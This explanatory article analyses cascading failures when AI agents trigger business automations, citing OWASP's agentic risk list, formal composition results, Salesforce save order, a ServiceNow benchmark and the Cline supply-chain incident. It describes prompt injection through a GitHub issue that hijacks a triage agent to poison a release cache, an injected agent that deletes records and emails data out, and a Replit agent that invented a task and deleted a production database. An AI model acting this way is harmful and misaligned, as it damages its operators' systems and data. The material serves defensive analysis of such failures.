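# Cascading failures in chains of automations triggered by AI agents

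## What a chain of agent-triggered automations is

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as reading a mailbox, editing a record or calling a payment service. Business software also contains automations, which are preset procedures that run whenever a particular event occurs, whether or not they use a model. An agent's action can trigger an automation that the agent did not choose. The result may trigger another automation or another agent, and the chain can run for several steps before a person looks at any of it. Some of these chains leak data, send money to the wrong account or take down a service, even though every action passed the check that applied to it.

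A small example from an accounts department shows most of the parts of a chain of agent-triggered automations. An email arrives in a supplier's name with new bank details. An agent that manages the supplier mailbox copies the new account number into the supplier's record. When the bank details change, a workflow (another word for an automation) in the accounting software releases any invoice that staff had put on hold because the old details no longer worked. Each afternoon, a second agent reads the released invoices, matches them against the supplier record and prepares a batch of payments, which the payment service sends at five o'clock. If the email came from a fraudster, the company loses the money even though every part of the system followed its instructions.

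Each action by one agent, automation or approver is a step. The steps form a chain because the output or side effect of one starts or feeds the next. The event that starts an automation is its trigger, which here was the edit to the record. A side effect is a change that an action makes beyond the result it returns to its caller. The mailbox agent asked the accounting software to save a record and got back a confirmation. The release of the invoices was a side effect, and the agent received no message about it.

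Every step also runs under an identity, the account or credential the software uses to recognise who is acting, and each identity has permissions. The mailbox agent's identity is allowed to edit supplier records but not to pay anyone, and the payment service has the reverse permissions. The agent's edit still determined where the money went, even though an auditor would probably approve of this separation. The chain therefore gave the mailbox agent a capability (something a component is able and permitted to do) that no list of its permissions would show.

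Most controls in such a system are per-step reviews, which are checks of one action or component without the rest of the chain. In the example, the agent is allowed to edit the field, the account number is well formed, the invoice matches the record, and the batch is under the daily limit, so every check passes. No step confirms that the supplier really requested the change before money is sent to the new account. A requirement like that is a chain-level rule, because it concerns the whole sequence or its end state. Enforcing it requires provenance, the record of where a value came from and what it has passed through. By the time the payment service reads the account number, nothing attached to it shows that it came from an unverified email.

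*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the literature on agent security, finds the same problem in tool use: a single call may look harmless while the full trajectory is unsafe. It argues that the whole trace of calls, arguments, observations and intermediate state needs protecting. This covers much more than checking calls one by one, but a trace of the mailbox agent's own calls would still end at the saved record, one step before the trouble starts.

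Chains like this have four kinds of link. The first is a hidden workflow, an automation that an agent's action starts and that neither the agent nor its reviewer sees, such as the release of the invoices. The second is a call from one agent to another, which hands over a task or a result along with some authority. The third is an approval by a person, a rule or another agent, which later steps treat as covering more than the approver looked at. The fourth is a financial automation, such as a payment run or a trading system, which moves money when data changes. That money is often hard to get back.

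An engineer designs an ordinary workflow before it runs, but agents, as the security vendor Adversa AI points out, form links to new tools, other agents and data sources at runtime. Part of the chain may therefore exist only when an agent happens to create it, and may not appear on any diagram.

### Second-order failures

In a second-order failure, every step had permission and worked as its designers intended, but the sequence of steps caused harm. Both conditions matter because a step can have permission and still malfunction.

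A cascading failure differs from a single destructive action, such as an agent deleting a production database with one command. That damage may be far worse than a misdirected payment, but it is complete when the command finishes, and a check on that command could have stopped it. A cascading failure also differs from a bug in one component. If the accounting workflow drops a digit whenever it copies an account number, payments go astray, but an engineer can find the bug by testing the workflow alone, and fixing it ends the problem. The supplier chain has no such bug. The mailbox agent, the workflow, the second agent and the payment service would each pass a separate test against its own specification.

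The payment service met its specification, which was to pay approved invoices to the account on record. One could still call it defective because it should have held payments to recently changed accounts, and any second-order failure can be redescribed as a broken step in this way. That description is partly right, and the repair is often made inside one step. But the missing requirement is visible only to someone who knows that a mailbox agent can write to the account record and that a workflow reacts when it does. The team that owns the payment service may not know either of these things.

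The boundary is still unclear in some cases, mostly those involving deception. An agent that files a false account number because its job is to file what suppliers send has done its job on bad input. But if hidden text in the email takes over the agent and makes it do something its owner never wanted, the first step has failed, and the later steps spread that failure. Real incidents can fall between these two cases, and an outside observer can't always tell which one applies.

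### OWASP's category of cascading failures

Security practitioners have a broader category for much of this, called "Cascading Failures". It is item ASI08 in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2025) published in December 2025. OWASP is a non-profit foundation known for its ranked lists of common software weaknesses, and it developed this list with more than 100 industry experts, researchers and practitioners.

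*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the co-lead of the OWASP list, gives OWASP's definition of a cascading failure: one fault or malicious event spreads between connected agents, "amplifying harm through chained autonomous actions". The slide is labelled "Release Candidate", so the wording may not be final. In Sotiropoulos's example from cyber defence, a detection agent misreads harmless traffic as the start of a coordinated attack. Other defence agents accept the alert as authoritative and escalate it through automated playbooks. These shut systems down and cut off parts of the network, causing an outage even though there was no attack.

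This definition covers faults that spread, and it is broader than the case where no step is at fault. In the example, the detection agent was wrong. The trade outlet SC Media likewise reported that OWASP describes an initial defect being amplified into system-wide impact, with symptoms that include rapid propagation and spread between tenants of a shared system. The supplier chain also fits under ASI08, since a fraudulent email is a malicious event, but so does any chain that begins with a bug, a hallucination or a corrupted file.

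OWASP also categorizes these cases differently. Some chains in which every action stays within policy appear under another item, ASI02, which covers the misuse of tools. Sotiropoulos's example there is an agent whose tool tidies up old records on request. An attacker's input leads the agent to treat valid records as old and delete them. The agent then uses its permitted email tool to send the deletion summary and the affected data out of the company. He calls this an "in-policy chain". A single compromised agent also usually belongs under some other item. OWASP's example for ASI10, "Rogue Agents", is a case from the coding platform Replit, in which an agent invented a maintenance task and deleted a production database.

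The list is weaker evidence that cascades happen than its confident tone suggests. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post that announced the list, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) insist that these risks are not theoretical, and they name an incident or exploit for six of the ten items. They name none for cascading failures and include only a line about false signals that cascaded through automated pipelines.

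*Cascading Failures*, a training lesson from the security company Snyk, describes a longer, hypothetical case in which a fault spreads between four agents that run a firm's cloud infrastructure. A planning agent proposes savings, a deployment agent carries out changes, a security agent checks them against policy and a monitoring agent reports on the result. After an update, the service that supplies usage figures has a units error, so production servers that are 30 to 80 per cent busy appear to be 3 to 8 per cent busy. The planning agent concludes that the firm is paying for idle machines, stores that conclusion in its long-term memory and proposes consolidating the servers.

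No person reads the proposal, because months earlier the platform team introduced a rule that automatically approves anything classed as a low-risk efficiency measure. The deployment agent scales the servers down without rechecking the figures. The security agent finds no violation, since running fewer servers does not in itself breach policy. The monitoring agent sees lower costs and fewer alerts and reports success, but there are fewer alerts because requests are being lost before they reach the undersized services. The planning agent takes the report as confirmation and looks for more services to shrink. Several hours later, customer-facing applications start to time out across several regions.

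Snyk stresses that every agent succeeded at its assigned task while the system failed. That is true of the four agents, but the usage service was broken, so the incident is a cascade in OWASP's sense and falls outside the narrower definition. It is still a useful case because the units error accounts for so little of the damage. The deployment agent treated the planning agent's authority to propose a change as proof that the change was correct. The approval rule was based on a change's category, regardless of how much of the system the change affected. Restoring the servers would not have ended the incident either, because the planning agent's memory still recorded the consolidation as a success and the agent would have proposed it again in its next cycle. Most of this could have happened without any broken component if the usage figures had been accurate but a week out of date.

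### Safe agents and safe collections

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) states that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". It concludes that analysing each agent separately cannot ensure the safety of a system made of several. The report came from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, and was supported by the Australian government.

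The claim is interesting because the setting is so favourable. Reid and colleagues consider only agents inside one organisation, which controls how all of them are configured and deployed. They leave out adversaries and open markets of agents, and they focus more on unreliable models than on scheming ones. In their typical case, a human-resources agent processes a new hire, IT agents provision access and finance agents set up payroll. Business units tend to automate their own work first and connect it afterwards, so nobody may have designed the combined system, even when it has a single owner and no one intends harm.

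They identify six ways in which such systems fail, and some support the claim better than others. In cascading reliability failures, one agent's erratic performance spreads through the network and gets reinforced on the way. This is close to ASI08, and a sceptic could fairly reply that an erratic agent was not safe to begin with. Much the same reply applies to conformity bias, where agents reinforce one another's errors and arrive at a false consensus. Mixed motive dynamics support the claim better because they don't require any agent to make a mistake. Each agent pursues a reasonable objective, but the joint outcome is worse than it needed to be.

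Reid and colleagues state the claim as a premise. Their report is a guide to analysing risk and doesn't measure how often safe parts produce an unsafe whole. They also focus on agents interacting with other agents, whereas half the steps in the supplier chain don't use a model. The claim seems likely to apply there too. They describe agents as more flexible than traditional automation but often less predictable, and a mixed chain combines the two. The workflow that releases invoices behaves the same way every time, even when an agent triggers it with an edit that the workflow's designer never expected an agent to make.

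How much of this companies allow in practice is less clear. In mid-2025 Reid and colleagues wrote that organisations were starting to deploy agents for complex tasks. By January 2026 Sotiropoulos rated the protocols through which agents reach tools and one another as near universally adopted, including by payment vendors. He rated agent registries as having strong standards but weak implementations, and judged the products that combine a registry with audit and policy enforcement, from Workday, Amazon, Microsoft, Salesforce and others, to be valuable but proprietary and incomplete. Jing and colleagues, also in 2026, describe agents moving quickly from prototypes into real systems, where they read files, edit state, coordinate with other agents and act over long periods, though two of their three leading examples are coding tools. These sources are good evidence that the connections exist,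 but much weaker evidence of how much authority agents have, since a company can adopt every one of these protocols and still require a person to approve each payment.

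## Why a chain can fail when every step passes review

Long chains are fragile because of compounding error, a familiar problem that has little to do with second-order failures. If a chain has 20 steps and each independently succeeds 99 per cent of the time, all 20 succeed only about 82 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 20). At 95 per cent per step, the figure falls to about 36 per cent. In every failed run, some step goes wrong, so a good enough check on that step would catch the failure, and making the steps more reliable makes the chain more reliable.

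In a second-order failure no step goes wrong, so making the steps more reliable doesn't help. If every part of the supplier chain worked 100 per cent of the time, the company would pay the fraudster every time. A mailbox agent that sometimes mistyped account numbers might even save the company money, because some of those payments would fail. Second-order failures and compounding error are easy to confuse because both tend to get worse as chains grow longer, but spending on reliability reduces only compounding error.

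### Six structures

Permitted steps can combine into harm in at least six ways:

- A forbidden path made of permitted links. A support agent may copy customer details into a project tracker, and the tracker may share its entries with an outside contractor. Company policy forbids giving customer details to contractors.
- A conjunction of harmless capabilities. One agent can add new suppliers and another can approve invoices. Neither can pay a supplier that doesn't exist, but together they can.
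- Amounts that add up past a limit. Any payment above $10,000 needs a manager's signature. An agent pays for a $24,000 job in three instalments of $8,000, and no manager signs anything.
- An order that matters. One job archives files, another deletes originals that have an archive copy, and another purges the archive. In that order they destroy the files, but if the purge runs before the deletion, the originals survive.
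- A feedback loop. An agent answers every message from a customer, and the customer's mailbox acknowledges every message automatically. Each reply is reasonable and the exchange never ends.
- A shared resource. Six reporting agents may each use up to a fifth of a database's connections. At the end of the month all six run at once, and the shop's checkout page can't connect.

In each case, someone reviewing a single step would need a fact from outside that step. They would need to know who else reads the tracker, the running total of the instalments, and whether the originals still exist before the purge. The reporting agents are an awkward case because no data passes between them. A diagram of which agent feeds which would show six separate boxes and might leave out the checkout page.

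Testing components in pairs doesn't solve this either. Starting from an empty archive, the three file jobs lose files only when all three run. Archiving and deleting leaves the archive copies, archiving and purging leaves the originals, and deleting and purging does nothing, because the deletion job finds no archive copies.

Real chains mix these structures. The supplier chain is mostly a forbidden path from an unverified email to a payment. Snyk's example of the shrinking servers adds a feedback loop.

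### Spera's theorem

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a formal proof for the case of conjunctions. In its model, a rule (S, T) means that a system with every capability in S also gains every capability in T. The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is everything the system can reach from A. Computing it means starting with A and repeatedly adding the results of every rule whose conditions are all present, until nothing new appears. A is safe when cl(A) contains no member of F, the set of forbidden capabilities.

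The counterexample needs three capabilities, u1, u2 and f, and a single rule that produces f from u1 and u2 together. Only f is forbidden. In the invoice example, u1 would be adding a supplier, u2 approving an invoice, and f paying a supplier that doesn't exist. The closures are:

- cl({u1}) = {u1}, which is safe.
- cl({u2}) = {u2}, which is safe.
- cl({u1, u2}) = {u1, u2, f}, which is unsafe.

The safe sets are not closed under union, meaning that combining two safe sets does not always give another safe set. For example, {u1} and {u2} are each safe, but their union is not. A reviewer who has certified two agents separately therefore has no guarantee that they are safe together. Spera defends the simplicity of the proof by arguing that better component checks could not remove the failure. That seems right, because {u1} has no flaw for a better check to find.

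Safety does carry over from a set of capabilities to its subsets, so within the model, removing a capability never creates a danger. This is less reliable in practice, where the removed capability might be telephoning the supplier to confirm a change. The model also treats capabilities as permanent once gained, and it doesn't represent amounts or time. It fits conjunctions and forbidden paths well, but it doesn't directly represent the three file jobs, where the harm comes from something ceasing to exist.

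Spera also claims that the failure cannot arise in a graph of pairwise links, where each capability leads to others on its own and no rule has two conditions. This is true while the links stay fixed, because anything two capabilities can reach together, one of them can already reach alone. But connecting two systems often adds links as well as capabilities. Suppose one company's agent writes customer details to its tracker, and a contractor's agent can read any tracker connected to it. Each system is safe alone. Once someone connects them, the details reach the contractor through single links, without any conjunction. Switching on an integration between two products adds this kind of link, so an audit limited to dangerous conjunctions would miss the leak.

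### How common conjunctions are

Spera examined 900 trajectories (records of the tool calls made during a task) from two public benchmarks to find out whether conjunctions matter in practice. At least one conjunctive dependency appeared in 42.6 per cent of them (95 per cent confidence interval 39.4 to 45.8). The rate was 47.4 per cent in ToolBench and 36.5 per cent in TaskBench.

These figures measure dependency, not harm. In the paper's running example, a travel system can book a flight only when it has both a price and a visa clearance, and this conjunction is what the traveller wants. The figures don't show how many conjunctions lead to anything forbidden, and Spera says they are not evidence of any particular safety incident. Measuring harm requires an experiment in which agents complete a chain and somebody judges the result.

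The 42.6 per cent figure is provisional even as a measure of dependency. An automated rule identified the dependencies in ToolBench, and two people who labelled a 10 per cent sample by hand agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). The same team's pipeline processed both datasets. Spera planned to repeat the work on two more benchmarks with independent labels, but the results were still pending in March 2026.

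The paper also reports that when tool results arrived at different times, a simple workflow planner broke conjunctive requirements in 38.2 per cent of cases by starting a step before all of its inputs were ready. This is an ordinary malfunction that a check on the step would find.

### The older result on secrecy

Spera concedes that the phenomenon is old. Logicians knew it from rules with several conditions, and security researchers have for decades studied attackers who combine privileges. Spera claims that only the formal treatment of agent systems is new.

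Computer security researchers had already found a subtler version of this problem in the 1980s. Non-interference is a secrecy property for systems that serve both trusted and untrusted users. It requires that nothing the trusted users do affects what the untrusted users observe, so the untrusted users can't learn about secret activity by watching the system. The original definition applied only to deterministic systems, where the same inputs always produce the same outputs. McCullough extended it to systems that can respond to the same inputs in more than one way. *A General Theory of Security Properties* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1997) explains the extended version informally. If some secret inputs are added to or removed from any possible run, there must be a way to adjust the secret outputs so that the result is also a possible run and the untrusted users see no change.

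Non-interference is not always preserved when systems are combined. Two systems can each prevent leaks on their own and still leak secrets when an engineer connects them. McCullough (1988) brought this problem to the field's attention in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*. McCullough also conjectured that non-interference is preserved when the connection contains no feedback, and Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved it. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, reached a matching result for the extended property, which holds when one system's output feeds another but in general fails once output can return to the system that produced it.

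The feedback condition helps distinguish between kinds of agent chain. The supplier chain runs in one direction, but a chain forms a loop when a workflow's notification arrives back in the agent's own mailbox. At least for secrecy, a one-way chain is much easier to build from separately checked parts.

Some stricter properties hold for a whole system of connected parts whenever they hold for every part. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes one called restrictiveness. The problem remains because practical tools often enforce something weaker. *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* (Rafnsson and Sabelfeld) shows that the condition behind tools such as Jif and SPARK Examiner can fail when two programs that both satisfy it run in parallel.

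### Problems with Spera's further claims

The three-capability counterexample is correct, and anyone can check it by hand. Several of the results that Spera builds around it are not.

Spera claims that closure gain, the number of capabilities that an addition brings, counting the addition itself, is submodular, meaning that an addition never brings more to a larger set than to a smaller one. The paper's own counterexample refutes this. Adding u2 to an empty set brings one capability, u2 itself, but adding it to a set containing only u1 brings two, u2 and f. This is to be expected, because the main theorem depends on conjunctions, which produce increasing returns.

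If gains did diminish, a designer who picked the most valuable addition at each turn would be sure of at least 63 per cent of the best possible total. Without diminishing gains, this guarantee can fail. Suppose u1 and u2 unlock 100 further capabilities together but none separately, while x and y each unlock one. A designer with room for two additions would pick x and y by this method and gain 4 capabilities, counting the additions themselves, when u1 and u2 would have given 102. The false assumption that gains diminish also appears in the paper's proposed defence against attackers who insert new rules.

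The First-Step Lemma also fails. The lemma is that every capability a system can safely add in one step lies on the near-miss frontier, the set of capabilities that are the one missing condition of some rule. But a capability that no rule mentions, such as looking up the weather in a system where nothing depends on the weather, is safe to add because it unlocks nothing, and for the same reason it isn't on the frontier. The three-capability example is also a counterexample. A system that starts with no capabilities can safely add u1, but the only rule lacks two conditions, so the frontier is empty.

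Spera uses the lemma to prove that a proposed "Safe Audit Surface" is complete, meaning that it accounts for every capability a system can safely acquire. The surface also includes a ranked list of the additions with the largest gains, and a long enough list might include what the frontier leaves out. But the ranking doesn't test whether an addition is safe, and the paper's soundness claim doesn't cover the list. For a system that has u1, the only candidate is u2, so u2 goes on the list even though adding it reaches f. An auditor who assumed that everything on the surface was safe would therefore approve the unsafe combination that the main theorem describes.

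A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that becomes safe if it loses any one member. Checking whether a given set fits this description is fast, because it only requires computing the closure of the whole set and then the closure with each member left out. For a set of ten capabilities, that takes eleven runs of an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the rulebook. Spera is therefore mistaken in claiming that this check is coNP-complete, which would mean that no known method is fast on every large case. Listing every minimal unsafe set can still take very long, because there may be exponentially many.

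Other questions about joined systems are hard. In *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation*, Gong and Qian found that most of the problems they studied in connecting separately secure access-control systems are NP-complete, even with very simple access rules. They also found that engineers can reduce the work by building a secure whole incrementally from secure local connections.

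If a company has a known set of agents and a written set of rules, it can check with little computation whether the agents can jointly reach something forbidden. Writing down the rules will probably take more work, because someone has to know, for example, that editing a bank account releases an invoice.

### A checker with the complete history

Defenders of per-step review can reasonably reply that a checker that knows every earlier step can block any forbidden sequence by refusing its last step.

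*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examines what an execution monitor can and can't enforce. Such a monitor watches each step of a running system and halts the system when it is about to break a policy. The standard example is a policy that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", where it allows sends, and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor stops it. The monitor judges one step at a time, but its state records the earlier read, so it can block the forbidden sequence even though reading and sending are each allowed on their own. Basin et al. (2012) give another example of a policy that monitors can enforce, history-based access control, in which a user's earlier actions affect what they may do next.

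Similar monitors could handle most of the six structures. A running total catches the instalments, a counter catches the endless replies, and a record of which files exist only in the archive catches the purge. Two agents that are each safe alone may be unsafe together, but Schneider points out that several monitors watching the same system enforce all of their policies.

The reply is consistent with the three-capability counterexample, which concerns checks that look at one component alone, but it changes the explanation of why review fails. Reviewing steps one at a time can work, but it fails when the checker can't see enough of the chain, when nobody has stated the rule for the whole chain, or when stopping the last step no longer helps.

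Newer guardrails for agents already use some history. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a model that judges each proposed tool call using the call itself, the user's request, descriptions of the tools and a record of the agent's earlier actions and their results. They report that feedback from the guardrail cut harmful tool calls by 65 per cent on average. But the record covers only that agent's own actions and the results it received. The four patterns studied are malicious requests, injected instructions, harmful tools and harmless tools with risky inputs. They do not include a run of acceptable calls that together break a company's rule.

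In the file-reading example, a monitor can block sending only if it recognises every way of sending, and Schneider warns that some may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". A workflow that emails a contractor whenever a record changes is one of those ways. A monitor that watches only the agent's email tool would miss it, because the agent only edits a record. The monitor must also keep its history where the agent can't edit it, or the agent could get past any rule that depends on that history.

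Even with a complete log of the supplier chain, a monitor would flag nothing unless a rule required confirmation of new bank details. Some requirements also cannot be written as a rule about a single run. Whether a secret has leaked depends partly on what the system would have done with a different secret, but a monitor observes only the current run. In practice it has to enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading, which also blocks many harmless messages.

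Stopping a chain may also come too late. In Schneider's example, a customer has paid for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else until they deliver the service, but it can't make them deliver. Nor can a monitor guarantee that no user waits more than a fixed number of seconds, because time keeps passing after the system halts. This matters for chains that take down a service, because halting more of the system may prolong the outage.

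Suppose one agent cancels a customer's old insurance policy and another then applies for a new one. If the insurer refuses, blocking later steps won't help. The time to intervene was before the cancellation, when nothing had gone wrong yet. A monitor that could delay actions, not just halt the system, could have held the cancellation until the insurer accepted the new application, but only if someone had foreseen the need.

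Computing a closure before the chain runs avoids the timing problem, because the closure covers everything the system could do. But it also produces false alarms, such as flagging two agents that could together pay an invented supplier even if neither ever tries to.

### When checking the parts is enough

Computer scientists have long known a method, assume-guarantee reasoning, that makes separate checks sufficient. Each component has a contract that states what it assumes it will receive and what it guarantees to do if that assumption holds. Every assumption must then follow from the guarantees of whatever feeds the component, or from something known about the outside world.

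McLean describes an influential framework by Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport. In it, a component meets its specification if it behaves as required or if its surroundings have broken the specification's assumption about them, so bad input doesn't count as the component's failure. Their composition principle lets an engineer work out from the components' specifications whether the combined system meets its own specification.

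Contracts for the supplier chain might look like this:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mailbox agent | Nothing about who sent the email | The supplier record matches the latest email |
| Release workflow | New bank details are correct | Held invoices become payable |
| Second agent | The supplier record is correct | The batch matches the invoices and the record |
| Payment service | Approved payments name the right account | The money goes to the account named |

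The design fails the check even if every component meets its own contract. The release workflow assumes that new bank details are correct, but the mailbox agent guarantees only a faithful copy of an email. A reviewer could find this gap from the table without running anything. Spera distinguishes the three-capability failure from assume-guarantee reasoning partly because no component in that failure violates a guarantee. No component violates one here either, but an assumption that no component guarantees is enough to reject a design.

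Contracts work well for shared resources. If each of the six reporting agents guarantees to use no more than a tenth of the database's connections, together they will use at most 60 per cent, which leaves the rest for the checkout page. A reviewer can then check one reporting agent without knowing what the other five are doing, because whoever set the limits has already added them up.

The Abadi–Lamport principle applies to requirements that can be judged run by run, and McLean shows that non-interference and related secrecy properties fall outside it. Shi, McDermid and Moffett (1993), in *Applying noninterference to composition of systems*, adapted the idea to non-interference by considering how the components actually connect, because secrecy properties that hold under every possible connection can be too strict for each component.

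Agents make the condition hard to meet. Nobody can write a row for a workflow they don't know about, and an agent that forms new connections while it runs would keep needing new rows. A language model's guarantee is also only probabilistic. If the mailbox agent copies account numbers correctly 99 per cent of the time, the contract holds 99 per cent of the time, and errors again compound along the chain.

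A company can put ordinary software around the agent to support the most important guarantees. The mailbox agent might be allowed to write only to a field for proposed bank details, and only an employee who has phoned the supplier could copy them into the live record. The release workflow's assumption would then depend on the permission system and the phone call, regardless of how the agent interpreted the email.

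## Workflows an agent starts without seeing them

Business software can make it hard to tell which components a chain contains. For example, when an agent changes one field in a customer record, the platform that stores the record might run a dozen procedures in response but return only a single confirmation.

### Inside a single save

Salesforce, a platform where companies keep customer records, documents this process in unusual detail. Its *Triggers and Order of Execution* lists 20 steps that the server goes through whenever someone saves a record.

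Suppose a support agent enters a $450 refund on a customer's case. Salesforce first runs any flows (automations that administrators build visually) set to run before a save, so the saved value may differ from the one the agent sent. Next come the company's own code, its validation rules, which might reject any refund above $500 without a manager's name, and a check for duplicates. Salesforce writes the record at step 7 but doesn't commit it, so it can still undo the change. After that, other rules can assign the case to another team, prepare a reply to the customer or alter the record again. Flows that run after the save can edit other records, each of which then goes through its own save. If the customer's account keeps a running total of refunds, Salesforce recalculates it and saves the account too. At step 19 it commits everything, and at step 20 it sends emails and starts any jobs that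 were waiting for the commit.

The company's validation rules run at step 5. At step 11, an older type of automation called a workflow rule can update the record again. Salesforce then repeats its own system checks but not the company's validation rules. If the agent's $450 refund passes the company's rule and a workflow rule then adds a $100 loyalty credit, the record ends up with a $550 refund and no manager's name.

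The result can also depend on details the agent's reviewer has no reason to check. When two pieces of custom code respond to the same event, Salesforce doesn't guarantee which runs first. It also skips steps 9 to 17 of its save procedure during a recursive save, which is a save inside another save. A flow that runs when an administrator tests it by editing a record by hand may therefore not run when the same edit happens during one.

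Code that runs after an update and then updates the same record will also trigger itself, repeatedly, until it reaches one of the platform's limits on computing or database use. Salesforce's guide for architects recommends running such code only when the relevant field has changed. This makes the automation idempotent, meaning that running it again has no further effect. If a limit stops a loop inside the save, Salesforce undoes the whole save, including the agent's edit. But if a job that starts after the commit fails, the edit stays in place and the customer may already have the email.

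The same guide rates a type of record as low in "automation density" if a single change runs fewer than 15 automations, and high if it runs more than 30. It also advises companies to create a permission that lets chosen accounts skip automations, for example when they load data in bulk or copy records from another system. This is sensible for bulk loads, but it means that the same edit can start a dozen workflows when one agent makes it and none when another does, depending on a setting that would not appear in either agent's log. An agent with this permission might also skip a protective workflow, such as one that holds payments after a change of bank details.

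### What the agent's log leaves out

*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test environment for measuring how agents cope with hidden workflows. It runs on ServiceNow, a platform for IT service desks, and contains 55 active workflows and more than 4,000 business rules, which are smaller automations that react to database changes.

In their main example, one workflow lowers a user's security clearance by a level when an assignment leaves the user with more than three assets. A second workflow reacts to the lower clearance by removing any asset that the user is no longer cleared to have. Suppose a user has level 3 clearance and three assets that need only level 1. An agent assigns two more, D and E, which both need level 3. If the workflows finish before the agent's next call, the two records look like this:

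| Agent's log | Database |
| --- | --- |
| Assign asset D: success | The user has four assets. Clearance falls from 3 to 2. The second workflow removes D. |
| Assign asset E: success | The user again has four assets. Clearance falls from 2 to 1. The second workflow removes E. |

Both workflows worked as their designers intended, but the user ends up with neither asset and has lost two levels of clearance. The agent's log records two successes.

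A routine edit can change far more than this. Gupta and colleagues reproduce part of an audit log, the database's record of changed fields, for one update to an incident ticket. The update made 88 changes across four tables. Most look like bookkeeping about response times, so a reviewer can easily miss the one change that matters.

In the main experiment, four leading models of late 2025 attempted 50 tasks that averaged 13 steps. When the models saw only their tools' replies, they completed 2 to 8 per cent of the tasks without breaking a stated constraint. When they could also see the audit log, they completed 14 to 30 per cent. Many failures looked like successes because the model had reached the goal. With tool replies alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the goal in 16 tasks but broke a constraint in 14 of them.

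These rates don't show how often ordinary office work goes wrong, because the researchers designed the tasks around workflow effects. Newer models may also do better. The improvement from the audit log is stronger evidence, since the same models attempted the same tasks with and without it. But even the best model failed 70 per cent of the time with the log. The log shows a change only after it has happened and doesn't include the rule that caused it. Gupta and colleagues point out that many companies couldn't give agents this information, because audit logs are slow and expensive and often require privileged access.

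### The confused deputy

A hidden workflow often runs under its own identity, so it can do things the agent that started it can't. Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that misuses its authority on behalf of a less privileged caller. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

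Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about its use, so the engineers gave it permission to write files in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. When one user named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because it had permission to write there.

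Hardy argues that the code for writing debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the engineers gave the compiler a new permission. To discover this, the engineers would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The compiler had both its own permission and its user's, and no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy's solution is to replace file names with references that both identify a file and carry the permission to write to it. A user could then pass the compiler only files that the user was allowed to change.

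The workflow that releases invoices in the supplier chain is also a deputy, and the mailbox agent is its caller. Hardy's point about permissions also applies, because an administrator who attaches a new workflow to the bank-details field gives more power to every agent that can edit that field, without changing any agent's permissions.

His solution is harder to apply because a workflow with only the mailbox agent's authority could never release an invoice, even when the change was genuine. Companies build many workflows so that people with few permissions can start something they couldn't do themselves, as when a customer's returns form starts a refund. To justify acting on a particular request, such a workflow must either make its own check or receive provenance with the data. The same is true when the deputy is a more privileged agent.

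### The Cline release of February 2026

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool. Its developers host its code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can report a problem by opening an "issue". On 21 December 2025, they added an agent to sort incoming issues. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's account of what followed, explains that any GitHub user could start this agent and that it could run commands on the machine that hosted it. Its GitHub permissions only let it read the code and write to issues, and it had no credentials for publishing software.

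The triage agent shared a cache with the project's other workflows, including the nightly release, which had the credentials for publishing Cline. A cache stores files from earlier runs so that later runs don't have to download or build them again. Someone could therefore write an issue that took over the agent and use it to put altered files in the cache. The nightly release would then load those files and run them with access to its credentials.

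In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) describes finding this path in late December. He reported it privately on 1 January, tried three more times to reach Cline and published his findings on 9 February. Within half an hour, Cline removed the triage workflow and started replacing its credentials. These included a token for npm, the public registry that distributes the command-line program, but Cline's staff deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan they had working Cline credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all the old tokens.

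At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. The program was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent that users hadn't asked for. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m., about eight hours later, and revoked the token. The news report *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that the security firm StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads during that time, and that Microsoft's security researchers noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. The number of affected developers may be lower than the download count, because automated systems also download packages.

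Nobody has publicly confirmed how the intruder obtained the token. Rizwan describes how an attacker could go through the agent and the cache, but doesn't say that anyone did. Khan reproduced only the takeover of the agent, in his own copy of the project. He also found suspicious failures in the nightly release between 31 January and 3 February, with traces he recognised from a cache-tampering tool he had published. He thinks the triage agent is the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it.

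| Link | What a reviewer would have seen | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public issue to triage agent | A problem report, and an agent with no publishing credentials | Rizwan confirms the weakness, and Khan reproduced it. That an intruder used it is inferred. |
| Triage agent to cache | A workflow with narrow GitHub permissions | Rizwan confirms that the workflows shared the cache. That the agent altered it is inferred. |
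| Cache to nightly release | A routine build, with some unexplained failures | Khan found signs of tampering. That the token was stolen here is inferred. |
| Token to public package | A valid token and a new version number | Rizwan confirms it. |
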